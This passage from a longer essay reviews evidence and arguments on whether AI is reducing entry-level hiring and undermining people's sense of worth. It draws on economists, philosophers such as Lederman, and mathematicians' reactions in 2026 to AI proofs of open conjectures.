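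The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

French researchers saw a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were also ending, as existing staff kept their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

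Canada is the main exception. Statistics Canada found that young people were struggling to get hired but that AI was not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for beginners could explain some of the decline elsewhere. The three studies give Cowen good support on total employment and weaker support on the closing of entry-level professional jobs, but they don't test his claim about status.

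### How fast

Cowen's reassurance depends on AI spreading slowly. He told DeepMind that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expects AI to be quicker, but thinks people he knows at Anthropic are "very, very, very wrong" to expect the rebuilding within a year or two. He told Hellermark that 40–50% of the American economy, including government, universities and much of health care, is too sluggish to adopt AI quickly. He therefore forecasts that AI will raise annual growth from about 2% to 2.5%, which over 40 years would leave the economy only a little over a fifth larger than it would otherwise be. Cowen says growth figures poorly capture things that didn't exist before, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer.

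Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, forecasts much faster change. According to Polemic Paine (2026) in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, Lin thinks AI may match the top human specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027. He expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable, with the supply of robots determining how quickly manual jobs disappear. Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist, sides with Cowen on the transition in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

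Lin's date is for what AI will be able to do, but Cowen told Hellermark in the Sana interview that human adoption is the bottleneck, not the quality of AI. He could accept the date and still expect hospitals and universities to take decades to change. He can't accept Lin's next step, that very capable machines will leave almost nobody with a job. Cowen said he would raise his growth forecast immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work, but he considers that highly unlikely. In many cases he expects startups to have to displace the old institutions, which can take a generation.

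Slow adoption would also protect some of the intellectuals Cowen expects to lose status soon, because many of them work at universities, which he considers among the slowest institutions to change. Tenured professors might keep their salaries and titles for decades, while graduate students find that departments have stopped hiring.

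## Objections about intelligence, achievement and human worth

The identity crisis Cowen and Balwit describe can happen only if many people measure their worth by their intelligence. Some critics think this has always been a mistake, and that AI will free people from it. Others think people who built their lives around intellectual achievement will lose something real that adapting will never fully make up for. Only Lee Rainie replied to the essay by name, and the other writers came to the same question independently.

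### Worth without cleverness

*AI as Liberation*, an essay published in the American religious magazine First Things in January 2026, welcomes the loss that Cowen and Balwit fear. It starts with the British sociologist Michael Young, who coined the word "meritocracy" in 1958 as a criticism. Young thought that a society that promotes the smartest turns success into a virtue in itself, and that its winners are often insecure, conformist and more competitive than they need to be. Their children now judge themselves by whether they got into Harvard or reached the corner office. The writer imagines a young doctor who sees herself mainly as a graduate of an Ivy League medical school. Software reads an MRI scan before she has put on her coat. She may keep a job, but it will be less impressive and pay less.

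The writer then takes an answer from Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist who expects people like her to look to faith for purpose. People keep up religious practice even when they don't feel like it, and much of its value lies outside the market. A faster machine can't spend the Sabbath with someone's neighbours for them. The answer rests on the claim that "we matter because we were created in God's image", whatever our diplomas or pay.

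If that is true, no advance in AI can threaten anyone's worth, because worth never depended on a comparison. But Cowen and Balwit could answer that they were predicting how people will feel, and that First Things predicts much the same. A doctor can believe that God values everyone equally and still be miserable when patients stop needing her judgment. The First Things writer hopes for a new religious awakening but gives no evidence that professionals who lose prestige will turn to faith rather than resentment.

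In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a secular version of this objection. He grants that something would be lost if AI did all the important work, but asks how many people are needed for that work today. He says most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, so perhaps the rest "should just get over ourselves". That is a good reason to doubt that the whole species faces a crisis, but it offers little help to the minority Cowen had in mind by 2026, who would have to make that adjustment in middle age.

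### Defining people by what machines can't do

In his book *Language Machines*, the scholar Leif Weatherby criticises what he calls "remainder humanism". Wisdom of Crowds, an online magazine of politics and culture, quotes him describing it as the habit of saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". Anyone who defends humanity this way is competing with machines, like John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Each new machine ability leaves less for people to claim, and Weatherby thinks ChatGPT's fluent language brought the approach to a dead end.

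His criticism applies to one of the essay's guiding questions, what exactly is special about human minds. If that means "what can people do that machines can't?", any answer may hold only until the next model is released. Weatherby would prefer scholars to accept that language models are creating a new culture, and to criticise that culture. But models can write criticism too, so a scholar who takes pride in doing it better is competing with machines again. Geoff Shullenberger, who reviewed the book, points out that Weatherby comes from an academic tradition that dismissed questions about human nature for decades. Shullenberger thinks neither Weatherby nor his colleagues can avoid those questions for much longer.

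Balwit could accept all of Weatherby's theory and still feel no better, because a person's pride in a skill doesn't depend on a definition of humanity. She never argued that writing quickly made her human.

### Lederman's argument for grief

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes having fits of dread about once a week since ChatGPT's release. He asks whether automating work would mean an irreparable loss of value in human life, and his answer is more hopeful than his dread would suggest.

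He begins with discovery, which his family taught him to see as one of life's great prizes. His childhood heroes were polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, after hauling his sledges by hand, and was devastated to have come "without the reward of priority". By 1926 Amundsen was flying over the North Pole in an airship, and the age of skis and dogsleds had ended. Only one person can be first to see a place. If AI makes the remaining intellectual discoveries first, nobody will be able to have a life of discovery like Amundsen's, even in mathematics or philosophy. A pessimist could conclude that humanity would lose something irreplaceable.

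Lederman rejects that conclusion with a thought experiment in which an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Fleming's life would be no worse for it, because he would still have saved the same people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, including the joy and understanding it gives the discoverer. The example is convincing about the value of Fleming's life, but it doesn't address how Fleming would have felt if he had known about the alien. Scott reached the South Pole after Amundsen, and learning that he was second ruined the achievement for him.

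Lederman finds service harder to give up. He thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so people would lose something if machines met every important need. The "hardline pessimists" add that nothing could compensate for this. He disagrees, partly because so much work is bad. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, became famous in 2021 for a post praising "lying flat", or giving up the struggle and doing as he pleased. Lederman also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of disease on the grounds that nobody would be left to rescue. He thinks love, friendship, magnificent art made by machines, and difficult projects that people choose for themselves could more than make up for the loss.

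He still feels dread despite this argument, and he explains why by describing Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for chestnuts at each stage of preparation. Young people no longer speak these dialects and don't want to be forced to stay in the valley. The old don't want to return to a time when they couldn't count on a meal, yet it is reasonable to mourn the dialects. A world without necessary work could likewise be better overall and still give people who grew up with such work good reason to grieve.

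Lederman gives the same answer to Dario Amodei, Balwit's boss. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, yet modern people don't find it so. Lederman agrees that future generations will be fine. He doubts that he will be, because professional Americans of his age have made work central to who they are, and "intellectual argument, however strong, is weak against the habits of years." Amodei also speculates that a century of technological change could happen within a decade. People adjusted to the washing machine, the dishwasher and air conditioning one at a time. The faster the changes Amodei forecasts arrive, the less time people working now will have to adjust, and the less his analogy can reassure them.

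Lederman fears losing the sense that he is part of a joint effort to advance knowledge, which could happen even if he kept his salary and title. He calls his own research a backwater, but he has that sense because he understands enough of other people's work. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that superintelligence will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches".

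Balwit could offer her ballet as a model. Lederman already rock climbs without being especially good at it, but he wouldn't know how to be proud of a life made up of such activities.

Cowen has a better reply in the example of Amundsen, who learned to travel by air and kept exploring after motors made dogsleds obsolete. Cowen's "AI maniacs" are doing something similar. But this works only as long as exploration still needs people, and Lederman ends his essay by imagining a time when "fully automated sleds" do all the exploring.

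A blog reader objected that only academics could fill their lives with hobbies and games. Lederman replied that academics are often worse at this than other people because they love their jobs so much. He added that he had wanted to show that hostility to a world without work comes from personal grief, not from a sound belief that such a world would be worse. Lederman's objection therefore applies to roughly the same people as Scripter's, those who have already built their lives around work.

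### Rainie and the experts

Rainie replied on 16 May 2025, four days after the essay was published. He took no side, and wrote that scores of experts had given a mixed verdict on whether AI would affect being human positively or negatively. He was referring to *Being Human in 2035*, a 286-page report from his own centre, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University. The experts wrote about whether people's deepening dependence on AI would have changed being human for better or worse by 2035.

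In their essays, they disagree on points that matter to Cowen and Balwit. Greg Sherwin, a technology consultant, expects AI to make true expertise and genius more valuable, which might console geniuses but not people who are merely very good at what they do. Eni Mustafaraj, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, worries that young people will see no point in thinking hard when AI can do it faster. She reports that student interest in her department's introductory programming courses has already fallen. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University expects status-seeking to persist, along with greed, boredom and love.

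The essays usefully show a range of possibilities, but they can't show how common a crisis would be. The contributors are specialists, not a sample of the public, and the question doesn't separate changes in what people can do from changes in how they value themselves.

### What people say makes them human

Rainie also recommended an experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, which they published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*, a set of five studies with 5,111 participants in all. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main steps. The psychologists listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought people shared with AI, including logic, language and memory, and ten they thought were distinctively human, including humour, morality and love. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small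 for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article about the "artificial intelligence revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then all rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Later studies tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Simmons doesn't report how much the ratings rose, so we can't tell from her account whether people rethought human nature or only shifted their emphasis a little.

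Participants did roughly what Weatherby warns against, putting more weight on whatever the machines seemed to lack. People who hear about AI start to value love and morality more, but the psychologists asked about humanity in general, not about the participants themselves. The finding may therefore support First Things less than it appears to. A copywriter could rate love as more essential to being human and still feel replaceable at work.

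Santoro and Monin suspected that people redraw the line between humans and machines because AI threatens their sense of being special. If so, a bigger shift would indicate more anxiety, making the result even less reassuring. They also expected participants to downgrade logic and the other attributes humans share with machines, but participants didn't. People who base their pride on reasoning apparently still think it matters, even as machines overtake them. Monin thinks the shift might eventually earn teachers and carers more respect and money, but participants could call kindness essential without giving anything up.

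How special people feel compared with machines may also depend on how humanlike the machines seem. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports nearly the opposite reaction to AI agents with social and emotional abilities. People attributed a humanlike mind to the agents, then judged real people, especially employees, to be less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the agents had abilities that no human has, so people may feel more special beside a machine that seems alien than beside one that seems warm.

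Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, came closer to measuring meaning in people's own activity. They showed the same public health campaign slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. Participants found the task less meaningful when they believed an AI was the author. But they were judging slogans somebody else had written, and their own professional pride was not at stake.

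### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians are a better test because many of them have built their identity on proving theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model, many of them solutions to famous open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it since about 2009. Their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had spent her whole career on, and Aaronson conceded that he "wasn't wrong". Aaronson thought she was probably feeling every emotion at once, but with two consolations: the conjecture was true, as she had always believed,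 and everyone who cared about solving clearly stated problems was "now in the same boat". The second consolation fits Balwit's earlier argument that people compare themselves mainly with their peers.

Moshkovitz's standing doesn't seem to have suffered. She spent the following weeks working through the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Nearly 200 people attended or watched her three-hour lecture on the proof in November. Like Balwit, she lost something that mattered to her while other people still valued her expertise. Her messages to Aaronson were partly hopeful. She called the proof's central construction "alien craziness", but imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

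A month later, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt satisfied to have been right, awestruck, disappointed that humans hadn't got there first, and tired. He added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. In August, Henry Yuen (2026) had described "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, after OpenAI's models reached a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. That work had led to some of the results he was proudest of.

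Losing the race to solve one problem is different from no longer being needed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that he never again expects to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it"; he expects to prove any further theorems for enjoyment or edification. Lederman had imagined people moving from necessary work to projects they choose for themselves, and Aaronson now describes his own research that way.

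In October Aaronson compared mathematicians to a hunter-gatherer who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest. When a giant resort hotel springs up beside him, he decides that his new job must be running wilderness retreats for the tourists. Amodei's example of hunter-gatherers was reassuring because their descendants don't miss hunting, whereas Aaronson's hunter-gatherer lives through the change himself. He keeps his skills and may even find customers, but nobody relies on him for food any more.

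How mathematicians describe the change seems to depend on their career stage. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career", though he wants the profession to protect what it values before AI destroys it. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls telling a lecture audience of about a hundred in Paris that something huge was over. He considered this "existential news" for them but not for himself, because he had left research more than 15 years earlier. Even the optimistic Avigad (2026) concedes in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that the future feels "dangerously uncertain" to students and early-career researchers.

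Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a September talk in Berkeley by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math. He told about 150 students and academics that some of them might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. Some of the audience were angry, and he couldn't get through a slide without many questions.

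A student's fear of having no career is hard to separate from a loss of identity. Professors with secure jobs, like Cowen, are better witnesses because they have less reason to worry about their careers, and several of them do report a loss of identity. But these professors chose to write about it, and mathematicians who feel little distress have less reason to publish a blog post.

Several mathematicians want the profession to change what it honours. Terence Tao, perhaps its most famous member, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had caused "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*). He urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with an answer from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding,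 not theorems by themselves.

Bessis shows from his own career how the present rewards work against this. He once announced his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, then realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. Credit goes to whoever is first, even when the field still lacks an explanation. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want to replace this "ownership culture" with one that values understanding and judgment. They propose that departments rely less on papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and mentoring.

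Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of passively asking what will happen to it. Aaronson, introducing the post, describes this as imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting. In May, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson had wondered whether mathematicians' role would be "reduced to" choosing interesting questions and understanding AI's answers. Choosing which mathematics is interesting can be a demotion or a vocation, depending on what a person took pride in before.

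Weatherby's warning also applies to mathematicians: if they value understanding because they think machines lack it, they may soon have to retreat again. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's write-up unreadable without AI help and asked GPT-6 Astra to piece together some of its claims. It would be safer to value understanding because it is good for the person who has it, regardless of who reached it first. Lederman accepts that understanding some truths is good in this way, but finds little comfort in it because he was "trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it".

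Not all mathematicians accept that their future lies in explaining AI's results. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson thinks that position is untenable because it protects mathematicians' careers without showing any benefit to the public. OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians neither endorsed nor condemned the release, but insisted that researchers must be able to pose their own questions and pursue their own approaches. It said they will need fair access to powerful AI and enough computing power to do so. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for one problem it solved in September, so mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions may depend partly on who pays for the computing.
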